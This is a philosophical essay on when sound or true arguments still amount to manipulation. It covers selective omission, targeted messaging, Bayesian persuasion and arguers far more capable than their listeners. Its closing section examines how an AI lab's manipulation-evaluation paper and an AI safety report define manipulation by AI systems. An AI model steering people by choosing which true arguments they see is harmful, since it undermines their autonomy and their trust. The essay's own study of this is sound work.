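Klenk first tests for indifference by asking whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one hadn't revealed reasons. He sees a problem with this test. Suppose you can influence Mr Spock, the supremely logical character from *Star Trek*, only by sending him written proofs, which always reveal reasons to him. You would pass whatever your motives, so by this test it would be impossible to manipulate him. Klenk thinks this is wrong and adds a second test, which asks whether the chosen method would have revealed reasons. But any proof sent to Spock passes that test too. It seems better to ask whether you chose the method because it would help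 him see his reasons.

Gorin and Klenk will usually agree about an argument the listener can check, because a persuader who makes it sound and clear also lets her see her reasons. They can disagree when she can't check it. Suppose the adviser verifies all 200 steps because he wants Mara to make the right decision, but doesn't care whether she understands any of them. Like Gorin's sincere persuader, he would withdraw the document if he found a mistake. On Klenk's account he may still be manipulating her, because he doesn't care how she reaches her decision.

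Cohen describes an arguer who goes further. He presents a valid formal proof and expects that his listener won't be able to follow it, will be too embarrassed to admit this even to himself, and will end up confused. Cohen thinks this is manipulation, even though nothing is wrong with the proof. The arguer is counting on the listener's failure to follow it. He may be completely sure that the proof is valid, so indifference to soundness can't be what makes him manipulative. An adviser who sent Mara 200 sound steps to discourage questions would be doing much the same thing.

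The sincere adviser can avoid this even if Mara can't check the argument. If he writes as clearly as the subject allows and tells her which sections she will have to take on trust, he cares whether she sees her reasons, even though she will see only some of them.

### Perhaps the wrong is only deception

In most of these cases the arguer hides something. If the man in *Trust Me* had announced his plan, his good advice would not have won your trust. One could therefore say that he wrongs you only by deceiving you about his motives, not by giving you the arguments.

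Gorin accepts that *Trust Me* involves hidden intentions. He describes a similar case in which Carlos tells his boss that her reorganisation of the distribution system was brilliant. Carlos believes this, but he would have said it even if she had done a terrible job, because he has had a bad performance review and wants her to like him. He deceives her only about why he is complimenting her.

But Gorin denies that manipulation always involves deception. In another of his cases, a man is competing for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, without hiding his aim. After a stressful event she starts drinking again, and he gets the job. He manipulated her openly, but he did it by exploiting a compulsion, not by offering a good argument, so it may still be that a good argument is manipulative only when the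 arguer has a hidden motive.

Cohen points out that concealing one's intentions often isn't deceptive, because no general norm requires people to disclose them. If so, an adviser who says nothing about his commission may not have deceived Mara. Whether his silence misleads her depends on what she is entitled to expect. When somebody offers her a long argument as advice, she will normally assume he believes it.

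As with the commission, disclosure may clear the adviser of blame. If he tells Mara that he hasn't checked the document and would have argued for keeping the land if that had paid better, many people would say that he warned her and she took a risk.

This suggests that, with sound arguments, much of the wrong does lie in the concealment. But besides hiding an embarrassing motive, the adviser who keeps quiet lets Mara believe that someone who understands the argument has found it sound, and that belief is most of her basis for judging it.

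### Perhaps a bad motive doesn't matter

The opposite objection is that giving a good argument from a bad motive isn't manipulation. In Cohen's example, Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. He truthfully tells her that she would meet people who could help her career, but he is hoping she will bring a friend he wants to go out with. Cohen doesn't think David manipulates her. In a second version, David approaches Dina himself, knowing that she is interested in him, and gives her the same reason with the same hidden hope. Cohen thinks David does manipulate her in this case.

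Cohen concludes that Gorin's definition doesn't specify which ulterior motives matter, and that we need a prior sense of what manipulation is to apply it. He adds that if everyone were a strict egoist, almost all good advice would have an ulterior motive, and calling all of it manipulative would be unhelpful.

These cases do show that an ulterior motive isn't enough. But David cares whether his reasons are good, because Cohen describes him as too honest to give any other kind. He speaks to Dina because he hopes to see her friend, but he would not have told her that someone useful was going to the party if nobody was.

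The adviser's commission gives Mara a reason to wonder whether he cares if the argument is sound, but it doesn't settle the question. An adviser can want the commission badly and still tear up the document when he finds a mistake at step 140. Whether he is indifferent depends on what he would have done about the mistake.

### Advocates who are paid to argue

A lawyer would usually have argued for the other side if it had hired her first. If a sound argument is manipulative when the speaker doesn't care whether it is sound, every closing speech may be an attempt to manipulate the jury.

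One response is to accept this. Cohen writes that lawyers manipulate witnesses, jurors, the court and each other, and could hardly do their job well otherwise. This isn't absurd if manipulation is sometimes harmless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is reasonable to think that trickery in games and athletic contests isn't wrong at all, and one might say the same of a trial in which everybody knows the rules. The political theorist Keith Dowding has stricter standards for persuasion in a deliberative democracy. Under his ideal conditions, people appeal only to reasons they accept themselves. A lawyer who had to meet this condition would have to turn many clients away.

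Klenk offers a way to be less severe. He describes a marketeer who puts up a poster about the actual benefits of a new medicine. She doesn't have to care about the aims of everyone who walks past in order to avoid manipulating them. On his account, it is enough that she chose the poster because it shows people reasons they have. (She has more trouble with Gorin's second condition, since the patients' reasons for taking the medicine may not be what motivates her.)

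A lawyer can be like this marketeer. She may be willing to argue for either side and not mind who wins, but still want the jury to see the best reasons for her client's case. She would be indifferent in Klenk's sense if she were just as willing to use a fallacy whenever she expected the jury to miss it.

Jurors also know that somebody has paid the lawyer to take a side, so they have no reason to treat her arguing for it as evidence that she believes it. An adviser who behaves like a hired lawyer but lets Mara think he is advising her denies her the chance to discount his advocacy in the same way.

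### The same document from two advisers

Suppose Mara could have received the document from either a sincere adviser or an indifferent one. The sincere adviser checked it and would have thrown it away if he had found it unsound. The indifferent adviser would have sent it even if it were unsound, and would have argued for keeping the land if that had suited him.

The document is sound and has the same wording in both cases, so Mara in fact loses nothing with the indifferent adviser. But if it had been unsound, only the sincere adviser would have been likely to stop it before it reached her.

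A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of the arguments that each adviser drafts are sound. The sincere adviser keeps all the sound ones and catches nine out of ten of the unsound ones. The indifferent adviser sends everything. As before, Mara accepts 95 per cent of sound arguments and 90 per cent of flawed ones, while the agronomist accepts 95 per cent and 5 per cent. When one of them accepts an argument, the probability that it is sound is:

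| | From the sincere adviser | From the indifferent adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mara accepts it | 91% | 51% |
| The agronomist accepts it | 99% | 95% |

For every 100 drafts, the sincere adviser's checking saves Mara from accepting about 40 unsound arguments, and saves the agronomist from about two. Both are better off with him, but Mara depends on him for nearly all of her protection. He also has to be competent. If he checked every draft and never caught a mistake, she would be no safer with him than with the indifferent adviser. (A sincere adviser can also mislead her by leaving things out.)

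The table probably understates the problem, because it assumes that the indifferent adviser behaves the same way with every reader. Gorin's argument suggests that he won't. An indifferent arguer uses good reasons when they are the most effective, and with the agronomist they usually are, since she would reject most bad ones. He therefore has a selfish reason to give her a sound argument. Mara most needs him to care about soundness, but she gives him less reason to, because a subtly unsound argument works almost as well on her and may take much less effort to write.

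If the indifferent adviser's firm has an expert check every document before it goes out, Mara may be as safe with him as with the sincere adviser. Gorin and Klenk could still say that he manipulates her, because his attitude hasn't changed. This makes it doubtful that the danger to Mara and the manipulation are the same thing. But if no one has checked the document and he lets her think he has checked it, he exposes her to the danger and conceals it. It seems fair to call that manipulation even though the argument happens to be sound.

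Suppose that before signing, Mara reads the indifferent adviser's journal, as you might have read the one in *Trust Me*, and learns that he would have sent her anything that would persuade her. The argument is unchanged and still sound. But if she had taken him for the sincere adviser, her confidence should now drop from about 91 per cent to about 51. The agronomist, who can check the argument, could read the same journal, think less of the adviser, and still sell.

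## True arguments that are selected, targeted or incomplete

Even the sincere adviser has to decide what to leave out. Suppose he knows the neighbour's field sold last year for twice the price per acre that Mara's buyer is offering. He is sure this doesn't matter, because the two fields have different soil. But the explanation is technical, and he expects Mara to treat the sale as a strong reason to hold out for more, so he doesn't mention it. His argument is still sound, and he still wants her to make the right decision.

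Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this kind of omission "rational manipulation". In his example, Anna and Bob are discussing the ethics of abortion, and Anna is strongly pro-choice. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position. The facts are true, but she thinks he would draw the wrong conclusion from them, so she avoids bringing them up. On Breakey's definition, a persuader rationally manipulates a listener if and only if five conditions hold:

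1. She aims to persuade him of a thesis.
2. She believes that the thesis is true and rationally justifiable.
3. She knows of some correct information that she suspects he might take as important evidence against the thesis.
4. She deliberately doesn't mention it, because she is concerned that it could mislead him into rejecting the thesis.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

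Because of the second condition, an arguer who doesn't care whether he is right is not a rational manipulator in this sense. Breakey is interested in people who believe what they argue for.

The definition leaves people a lot of freedom in how they argue. Anna may put her best points first. She may also skip the facts about fetal development if she only wants to avoid a tedious digression and doesn't mind what Bob ends up believing. If she has five minutes, she can cover only what she considers most important. Lack of time is a weaker excuse in a long discussion, and an adviser who gives a 200-step argument can hardly claim he had no room to mention the neighbour's field. Mentioning a fact in the fine print so that nobody will notice it still counts as suppressing it.

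### Three objections to what Anna does

Breakey's first objection is that Bob hasn't consented. Persuaders usually present their case as thorough, partly because this makes it more convincing. Bob naturally wants to decide using everything he would consider relevant, and Anna is withholding some of it. Her strategy fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", because it would stop working if Bob knew about it.

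Anna also fails to respect Bob's epistemic autonomy, or his standing as someone who can think for himself. She could have told him the facts and argued about what they show, but she decides that he would reason badly and substitutes her judgement for his without his noticing. This may leave him with a true belief that he can't defend if he comes across the facts later, and he may then stop trusting Anna. She also loses the chance to learn from him if she is the one who is mistaken.

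The remaining objection concerns personal autonomy, or who gets to run a person's life. Even if Anna reasons much better than Bob, that gives her no right to make his decisions. If she controls what he believes, the choices he bases on those beliefs are less his own. Breakey adds that people value thinking things through for themselves, not only because it tends to give them true beliefs.

Some of these objections apply to Mara more strongly than others. She has little ability to judge whether a difference in soil explains a difference in price, so the adviser isn't ignoring a skill she could have used. But she didn't agree to let him choose her evidence, and it's her job as trustee to make the decision. She could also have used the information without understanding soil, for instance by asking a land agent why the neighbour got so much more.

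### When the listener should expect omissions

Breakey's fifth condition exempts many ordinary omissions. Jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some facts from them, such as a defendant's past misconduct. Customers expect salespeople to argue for their own products. In an openly hostile debate, nobody expects help from the other side. A student can't complain that a science teacher left out conspiracy theories, because the teacher's expertise makes clear what she will and won't discuss.

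Other cases are less clear. If your best friend sells cars, you may expect him to be frank with you, while he thinks he is just doing his job. A patient may expect a doctor to mention anything she would find relevant, while the doctor thinks he should stick to the medical science. Breakey holds that rational manipulation is possible in such cases, because only a *compelling* reason for the listener to expect omissions would rule it out. Mara's adviser is in a similar position if he also earns commission on sales.

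Breakey also defends teachers who leave out facts that would confuse young children. Children have a weaker claim to decide for themselves, and good teaching will eventually enable them to judge what their teachers left out. Neither point covers Mara very well, because she is an adult and the adviser isn't teaching her the soil chemistry she doesn't know. But Breakey also mentions that a learner can knowingly agree to let someone else choose what she hears. Mara could do this by telling the adviser to include only what he thinks she needs.

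### Perhaps the omission helps her

Free extra information can't make a perfect reasoner do worse on average, because she can always ignore it, but people who misread evidence may do worse with it. Mara understands what it means for a field to sell for twice the price, but she can't check the explanation of why that doesn't matter. If the adviser gives her both, she may turn down a fair offer and wait for one that never comes. He may help her decide correctly by leaving out the sale.

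Breakey discusses a similar argument about science by the philosopher Stephen John. In the "climategate" controversy, people lost confidence in climate science after seeing how some climate scientists worked. John thinks laypeople have an idealised picture of science, so normal practices, such as excluding some data sets, look like misconduct to them. He concludes that experts sometimes have good reason to hide how science works, because openness would make laypeople's beliefs less accurate.

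Breakey replies that we don't usually think good consequences justify overriding someone's consent and autonomy, though he allows that they might in rare emergencies. A lawyer has special duties that permit her to keep some things quiet, but those duties are public knowledge, whereas John's scientists would have to keep their policy secret. Breakey adds that persuaders tend to overestimate their own judgement, so they will think an omission is justified more often than it is.

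This last point is especially important when the listener can't check the argument. If the adviser is wrong about the soil, the neighbour's sale is one of the few facts that could lead Mara to find out. By leaving it out to keep her from making a mistake, he also makes it harder for her to discover his own.

He also has an option that John's argument overlooks. He could write, "I have left out a recent sale nearby because I think it would mislead you, but I will gladly go through it with you." That one sentence would let Mara choose whether to trust him, ask for the details or hire somebody else to look at them. She might still decide badly, but he would no longer be choosing her evidence without telling her.

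### Different truths for different people

A speaker can also leave out different things for different listeners. Mitchell (2024), in *A Too Intimate Internet*, imagines a politician called Peter who decides to campaign using only honest, well-supported arguments. He realises that each argument will persuade some voters and not others, so he collects data about the electorate and uses algorithms to show each voter only the arguments most likely to persuade them.

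Mitchell thinks Peter misleads the voters. He draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in a conversation normally expect each other to be as informative as its purpose requires. Suppose a driver asks you the way to the station, and you truthfully say it is at the end of the next road but don't mention that the road is one-way in the opposite direction. She will assume you would have told her about any such problem, so you have misled her without saying anything false. In the same way, Peter's voters will assume they have seen more or less everything he stands for.

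Peter might say that he has to be brief. Mitchell answers that showing each voter only a few arguments doesn't make the campaign any briefer, because it repeats them in posts, articles and adverts. Peter could have used that space to show everyone all of his arguments.

Breakey's account seems to excuse only part of what Peter does. People expect politicians to argue for their own side, so voters know that he won't publicise the case against himself, but they may not know that their neighbours are seeing a different campaign, with policies they themselves would dislike. If everyone knew how he chose his messages, Mitchell's objection would be much weaker.

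Mitchell and Douglas criticise an older version of the same tactic, which Claudia Mills considers acceptable. In her example, a politician talks about jobs in a blue-collar neighbourhood and mentions his support for gay rights only to a gay and lesbian lobbying group. He doesn't tell that group that he plans to cut medical research on AIDS. Mills points out that nobody can cover every policy at every event. Mitchell and Douglas reply that he avoids some topics that matter a great deal to his audience because they would lose him votes, so he isn't choosing the topics that matter most to each audience.

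It is unclear how well targeting works. Mitchell and Douglas cite a study of Facebook adverts in the 2018 midterm elections in Texas, which found almost no overall effect on turnout. Adverts about abortion raised turnout among women in competitive districts by 1.86 percentage points, but a result for one subgroup calls for some caution when the overall effect is close to zero. Another study they cite found that the benefits of targeting were limited and depended heavily on context.

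Targeting can also help the listener by sparing her information she has no use for. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models firms and campaigners who use personal data to decide what to tell each person, and shows that both sides can benefit. According to the published version's abstract, a law requiring consent to collect such data helps people when they are unwary of this targeting, the firms face little or lopsided competition, and firms can charge different customers different prices.

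### What can be wrong with rational persuasion

Mitchell and Douglas don't rely on a single theory of what makes influence wrong. They list five features that plausibly make it *pro tanto* wrong:

- It interferes with the person's autonomy.
- It induces her to make a mistake.
- It treats her as less than a moral or rational equal.
- It harms her.
- It comes from someone who lacks the standing to influence her in that way.

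They then look for these features in cases that meet their four conditions for rational persuasion. The politician who tailors his message plausibly induces a mistake and fails to treat his audience as equals. In another example, Bertha has just found out that she is pregnant and isn't sure whether to have an abortion. Alice, who barely knows her, immediately gives her excellent reasons for one option. Alice leaves nothing out, but she speaks too soon and it isn't her place. She may also make it harder for Bertha to work out what she herself wants.

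Someone can use true statements to rationally persuade a person of something false. Suppose Charles wants to know whether the shop round the corner is open. A friend has just seen that it is closed but wants him to think it is open. She tells him that it is normally open at this time, that the sign in the window lists these hours, that today is a weekday, and that none of the regular customers he has spoken to mentioned a closure. All of this is true and supports the conclusion that the shop is open, so Charles reasons well but ends up with a false belief.

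People can be misled about climate change in the same way, because laypeople can't easily tell how strong a piece of evidence is. Mitchell and Douglas describe an experiment in which some people learned that 97 per cent of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change. Others also learned of a petition against that view signed by 31,000 supposed scientists. The petition is weak evidence, since 31,000 is a small share of all scientists, but it cancelled out the 97 per cent figure's effect on how much consensus people thought there was.

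### A test that steers a perfect reasoner

Charles would have reasoned differently if he had known what his friend was doing. But an economic model shows that true information can steer even someone who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the speaker is doing.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50 per cent. Both initially think it is 30 per cent. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, such as which forensic tests to order, but must report the result truthfully. The judge knows how the investigation works and that he designed it to get convictions.

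If he runs no test, the judge acquits everyone. If he runs a perfect one, she convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty. He does best with a test that flags every guilty defendant and also flags each innocent one with a probability of 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, we would expect:

| | Flagged, so convicted | Cleared, so acquitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
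| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Half of the flagged defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60 of them, even though she knows that only 30 of the 100 defendants are guilty. (At exactly 50 per cent she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. If he flagged 29 innocent defendants instead of 30, she would strictly prefer to convict.)

No other test could get the prosecutor convictions in more than 60 per cent of cases. The judge's confidence in guilt after the test, averaged over all cases, must equal her original 30 per cent. If she convicts in a share *p* of cases and is at least 50 per cent confident each time, then 0.5 × *p* can't be more than 0.3, so *p* can't be more than 0.6. The prosecutor reaches this limit by making her exactly 50 per cent confident of guilt when she convicts and certain of innocence when she acquits.

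The judge makes no error. Kamenica (2019) explains in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* that the judge's beliefs are well calibrated: when she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of guilt, the defendant is guilty half the time. But the prosecutor's test doesn't make her verdicts more accurate. Without it, she would acquit everyone and be right about the 70 who are innocent. With it, she convicts 60 defendants she would otherwise have acquitted, and is still right about 70 in total, 30 of them guilty and 40 innocent.

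The judge would do better if she could commit in advance to a higher standard of proof. If she convicted only when guilt was at least 90 per cent likely, the prosecutor could win at most a third of cases, and his best test would flag only about three of the 70 innocent defendants. The judge would then be right in about 97 of 100 cases. So a listener who is harder to persuade can push the speaker to produce better evidence.

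The adviser could do something similar by choosing the surveyor. Suppose he hires one who labels every saline field "at risk", along with many that are fine. If Mara knew this, she would give the report the modest weight it deserves. If she didn't know, he could do even better than the prosecutor. A judge who wrongly thought that the prosecutor's test flagged only one innocent defendant in 20 would be about 90 per cent confident that a flagged defendant was guilty, when the true figure was 50 per cent. While the judge believed this, the prosecutor could get every defendant convicted by using a test that flagged them all.

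### Why silence can give a speaker away

The prosecutor chooses what to find out. If a speaker instead already knows the facts and can only choose which to reveal, a sceptical listener may be able to make him reveal them all. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more a buyer orders. He can conceal any of the data but can't misreport them. The economist Sanford Grossman analysed a similar situation the same year.

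To adapt the idea to Mara, suppose she is deciding how many acres to sell, and she will sell more the better she thinks the buyer's offer is. The adviser has a professional valuation, which puts the offer at one of five figures: 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 per cent of what the land is worth. Mara thinks these are equally likely. She knows that he has the valuation and that he wants her to sell as much as possible.

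If the adviser keeps quiet and Mara learns nothing from his silence, she will expect the offer to be 80 per cent of the land's value, the average of the five figures. An adviser whose figure is 90 or 100 would therefore show her his valuation. But if those advisers always speak up, silence must mean 60, 70 or 80, which average 70, so an adviser with 80 will also want to show his valuation. Silence then means 60 or 70, so the one with 70 speaks up too. Mara can therefore infer that a silent adviser has the worst valuation, and he gains nothing by hiding it.

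If the buyer can detect that the salesman is withholding something, and communication costs nothing, the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing. Milgrom calls this strategy "extreme skepticism". The salesman's best response is then to disclose everything.

This is consistent with the result about the prosecutor. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their result still holds if he can hide his test's outcome, provided the judge knows which test he ran and can verify anything he reports. She would treat his silence as bad news for his case. A sceptical listener can get a speaker to reveal what he knows, but not what he took care not to find out.

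### What a sceptical listener has to know

Mara got the truth out of the adviser in the valuation example because I gave her several advantages, most of which she doesn't have in the original story.

She knew the valuation existed, but she has never heard of the planned railway station or the neighbour's sale, so she doesn't notice that the adviser leaves them out. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has lower lifetime costs. To be properly sceptical, the customer would need some idea of what other charts the salesman could have shown.

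Mara's doubt about whether the adviser has a valuation is enough to let him hide a bad one. Suppose there is only a 50 per cent chance that he has a valuation. When he says nothing, Mara can't tell whether he is hiding bad news or has no news. If advisers with a 60 or a 70 keep quiet and the others speak up, her best estimate after silence is about 76 per cent. That is higher than the valuations the quiet advisers hold, so they continue to hide them.

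She also knew what the adviser wanted. If she hadn't known about his commission, she wouldn't have known which facts he would want to hide. She might even have assumed that he would warn her if the offer were low.

The valuation was easy for her to read and verify. But if the adviser discloses a soil report she can't understand, she still doesn't learn what it says. And if he isn't reliably honest, she can't be sure a report is genuine unless she can check it with the laboratory.

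Finally, Mara could choose how many acres to sell, so slightly better news always led to a slightly larger sale. In the original story she has to sell all the land or none of it. Suppose she will sell if she expects the offer to be at least 80 per cent of the land's value. If every adviser stays silent, she expects exactly 80 per cent and sells. An adviser with a valuation of 100 has no reason to show it, because she is already selling all the land. Bad valuations can then stay hidden among the good ones. Mara could prevent this by refusing to sell without a valuation, but only if she knows to ask for one.

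The second trustee, the agronomist, is better placed to be sceptical. She knows that a normal soil report includes a sodium reading, so she would notice if it was missing and wonder why. But she may never have heard of the railway station either.

This also helps explain why Breakey's fifth condition matters. Milgrom's buyer assumes that the salesman will hide anything unfavourable, but Breakey's listener has no compelling reason to expect this. If Bob were as sceptical as Milgrom's buyer and knew that relevant facts about fetal development existed, Anna's silence about them would make him suspicious, and her strategy would probably fail.

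### Whether selection bypasses reason

The prosecutor doesn't bypass or impair the judge's reason. The judge understands his test, knows his motives and believes exactly what her evidence supports. He may do something wrong, but the obvious victims are the innocent people she convicts. Selecting true information to influence someone therefore doesn't, on its own, bypass their reason.

Persuading someone by engaging their reason can still misuse it. Like Tom Sawyer, Charles's friend needs her target to reason his way to a false conclusion. It is harder to say that Anna misuses Bob's reason. If she is right about abortion, his reasoning leads him to the truth, though only because she has kept him from evidence that he would have misjudged.

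I think Anna, Peter and Mara's adviser also each let the listener believe that she has seen roughly everything she would consider relevant. This belief is false, and it matters because people who think they have seen everything relevant usually stop looking. That makes the wrong a form of trickery, even though every statement is true. The judge's case is different because nobody has given her a false impression of how the prosecutor chose the evidence.

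Breakey's sunlight test can reveal this kind of trickery. The prosecutor passes because the judge already knows his method. The adviser fails if learning that he had left something out would lead Mara to call a land agent.

The test applies to the agronomist too. She can check all 200 steps and confirm that they support selling, and still not know about the station. Her expertise protects her much better against bad arguments than against good ones that leave something out.

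## When the arguer is far more capable than the listener

Mara's adviser knows more than she does about soil and tax, but otherwise the two of them may be much alike. Another adviser might know far more than she does, reason far better, or be far better at predicting what will change her mind. He could also have one of these advantages without the others. A fortune-teller, for example, may be very good at reading her clients while knowing nothing about soil.

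### Knowing more and reasoning better

Suppose a doctor tells a patient that two of her medicines interact badly and that she should stop taking one. The patient is a judge who reasons at least as well as he does, but she can't check what he says because she knows no pharmacology. It would be odd to accuse him of manipulating her just because he knows more.

A doctor can manipulate a patient in ways that depend little on medical knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a case from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King in which a patient isn't convinced that he should take a drug, but agrees because the doctor has made clear that a refusal would be upsetting. Faden, Beauchamp and King count this as manipulation. A doctor who had misread the patient's notes could apply the same pressure.

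A primary school teacher knows more than her pupils and reasons better. Suppose she uses counters to show them that two odd numbers always add up to an even one. She arranges the counters for each number in pairs, with one left over, then pairs the two leftover counters. Few of the children could have thought of this, but they can all see that it works. Here her better reasoning makes the argument easier to check, because it let her find a simple one.

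By the end of a trial, jurors have heard the same evidence as the lawyers, so the lawyers' remaining advantage is mostly skill in argument. A good lawyer might point out a detail in the phone records that every juror missed but can confirm once she mentions it. She could also use her skill to hide a fallacy, so the jurors are at more risk from her than from a clumsy lawyer. But if she never hides anything, her skill alone doesn't make her manipulative.

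The more capable the arguer, the fewer of his mistakes and tricks the listener will catch, and the more she depends on his care and honesty. That gives him a reason to be careful, but being able to manipulate her doesn't mean that he has done so.

An arguer can also exaggerate his advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of common tactics includes making people doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on your advice. An adviser can honestly tell Mara that she can't check the section on soil. But if he also convinces her that she can't understand the trust's accounts, which she has read competently for years, he gives her a false belief about her own abilities. On a trickery account, this is manipulation even if every step of his argument for selling is sound.

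### Predicting what will move her

Suppose the adviser has three sound arguments. One shows that next year's rent won't cover the trust's costs, another that a sheep farmer would pay more for the lower field than the present tenant does, and another that the trust can afford to drain that field. All three conclusions are true. But he knows Mara so well that he can foresee how she would respond to each argument. If she hears the one about the rent, she will sell the farm. If she hears the one about the sheep farmer, she will lease him the field, and if she hears the one about drainage, she will have it drained. If the adviser says nothing, she will leave things as they are.

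He can therefore decide what happens to the farm without saying anything false or unsound. More generally:

1. The arguer knows what the listener will decide after each thing he could say, including nothing.
2. Her decision depends on which of these he says.
3. Therefore, when he chooses what to say, he chooses her decision.

The second premise isn't always true. His foresight would give him no control if Mara would sell no matter what she heard, or if she already knew all three arguments and weighed them the same way however he presented them. His control comes from what she wouldn't otherwise find out and from how much the presentation affects her.

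That power could still be considerable. Someone with ten arguments can present any selection of them in any order, which gives him 9,864,101 options, including presenting none, and he needs only one that leads to a sale. He has more control than the prosecutor had when choosing a forensic test, because the prosecutor couldn't foresee the verdict on any particular defendant.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen thinks that seeing an influence as manipulation partly means seeing it through the metaphor of "mechanification", or operating a person like a machine. The metaphor fits this adviser well because he could list arguments with the decision each would produce, as if labelling the switches on a machine.

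But Mara is reasoning properly whichever argument he gives her. If she sells because the rent won't cover the costs, she understands that reason, and it does count in favour of selling. The adviser relies on her reasoning to get the result he wants, so he doesn't literally bypass it. Predicting what someone will do isn't always disrespectful, either. You may think so well of a friend that you are certain she will return a lost wallet.

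### Foreseeing and aiming

An adviser with this much foresight seems unable to avoid steering Mara, since even his silence has an effect he can predict. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, make a similar point about ordinary advisers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate. If she gives both, she still has to give one first. If nobody can avoid steering, it may seem unfair to object to it.

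The passenger who deliberately bumped his rival off the crowded train had a similar excuse, but it didn't excuse what he did. We can also distinguish foreseeing an effect from aiming at it. A doctor may foresee that a patient will sleep badly after hearing his diagnosis, but she doesn't tell him in order to keep him awake. Similarly, the adviser may foresee that the argument about rent will lead to a sale, yet give it first because it matters most. We can test whether he is aiming at the sale by asking whether he would still have begun with the rent if he had foreseen that Mara would then keep the land.

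The adviser's foresight sometimes makes this defence harder to use. Suppose he could reasonably order the arguments by the money at stake or by urgency, and Mara would sell the field after hearing them in one order and lease it after hearing them in the other. An ordinary adviser could pick either order without thinking about it, but this adviser knows that his choice of order will determine what she does.

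He could toss a coin to choose the order, or ask Mara which she prefers. He could also tell her that the order would change her decision. She would probably want to know this, since it suggests that she hasn't settled how much each consideration matters to her. He would foresee her response to that too, and her decision would still depend on what he says. But he can choose what to say without regard to the decision he wants, which seems to be most of what people want when they object to being steered.

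It also matters what the arguer uses his foresight for. A good teacher predicts which explanation her pupils will understand, while a salesman may predict only which one will make the customer buy. The two can look the same until an explanation would help the customer understand her options but lose the sale. On Klenk's account, a salesman who leaves out that explanation to save the sale manipulates her, because he doesn't choose his methods for their potential to reveal reasons.

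The power to predict someone is therefore not manipulative in itself. But unlike superior knowledge and reasoning, it lets the arguer pick the decision he wants the listener to make and then look for a sound argument that will produce it. Mara could check every line of that argument without learning how he chose it.

### When only one side can change its mind

In an ordinary argument, either person may persuade the other. If a friend urges Mara to sell, she may convince the friend that she shouldn't. But she won't change the mind of an adviser who has already thought of every objection she could raise. He can also study her, while she has little chance of understanding him. Even if his arguments are sound and he wishes her well, one might object that this lack of reciprocity keeps them from talking as equals.

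But a teacher does nothing wrong just because her pupils will never change her mind about seven times eight. It seems enough that she *would* change it if they had a good point. Mara might well have one, because she may know about a promise the family made to the tenant, which the adviser couldn't learn from any amount of soil chemistry. The lack of reciprocity becomes more objectionable if he asks for her objections only to find out which argument will work on her. He chooses to do that, and a much less capable adviser could do it too.

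A capable arguer could also insult Mara by arguing with her at all. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that offering someone reasons can be paternalistic when the persuader distrusts her capacity to recognise or weigh the reasons that bear on her own good, and that it can then insult her and intrude on a matter that is hers to decide. Suppose Mara's brother-in-law, unasked, gives her five good reasons not to lend her daughter money. She thought of all five long ago, and she may reasonably resent his assumption that she hadn't.

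When one person is far more capable than the other, this distrust may be accurate. Whether it is insulting seems to depend more on the subject than on the size of the gap in ability. The adviser has good grounds to doubt that Mara would interpret a salinity figure correctly, and she probably wouldn't take offence, just as she wouldn't mind if a pilot doubted that she could land a plane. She has much more reason to object if the adviser assumes that she can't judge how much the farm means to her own family.

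Silence can be just as insulting. A doctor who doesn't explain a treatment because he thinks the patient is too stupid to follow also shows distrust, and leaves her with less information. Persuasion may also be paternalistic only in a limited sense. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic, it is *epistemically* paternalistic, meaning roughly that it interferes in someone's inquiry to improve her beliefs. When Mara asks an adviser for his opinion, she invites him into her inquiry, so it is hard to call his answer interference.

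Even where Tsai is right, the persuader isn't necessarily manipulating anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who keeps giving a person rational arguments about a decision that is hers to make, after she has made clear that she doesn't want them. He tries too hard to influence her, but he doesn't seem to manipulate her.

### Definitions as the gap grows

Some recent definitions give strange results when the arguer is far more capable than the listener. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind, requires that the evidence withstand the listener's scrutiny. If this means only that she examines the evidence and finds nothing wrong, the condition becomes easier to meet as the gap in ability grows. Almost any evidence about soil, for example, will withstand a five-year-old's scrutiny.

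The researchers also require the persuader to have transparent goals and to provide sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, so a clever liar still wouldn't qualify. But these requirements apply only to the persuader, and when the listener can't assess the evidence, her own scrutiny adds no further safeguard.

Alternatively, evidence might withstand scrutiny only if the listener would have noticed a serious flaw. Then a far more capable arguer could rarely persuade anyone rationally of anything difficult. He wouldn't necessarily be manipulating them either, because the researchers define manipulation as *deliberately* circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason. A sincere adviser who explains soil chemistry to Mara as well as he can would be neither persuading her rationally nor manipulating her.

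The standard in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which refers to full awareness or understanding, has the opposite problem. As the gap in capability grows, the listener understands less of what she hears, so more influence counts as manipulation. An honest explanation could therefore be manipulation by this standard and rational persuasion by the other, and the conflict would be sharpest for the most capable arguers.

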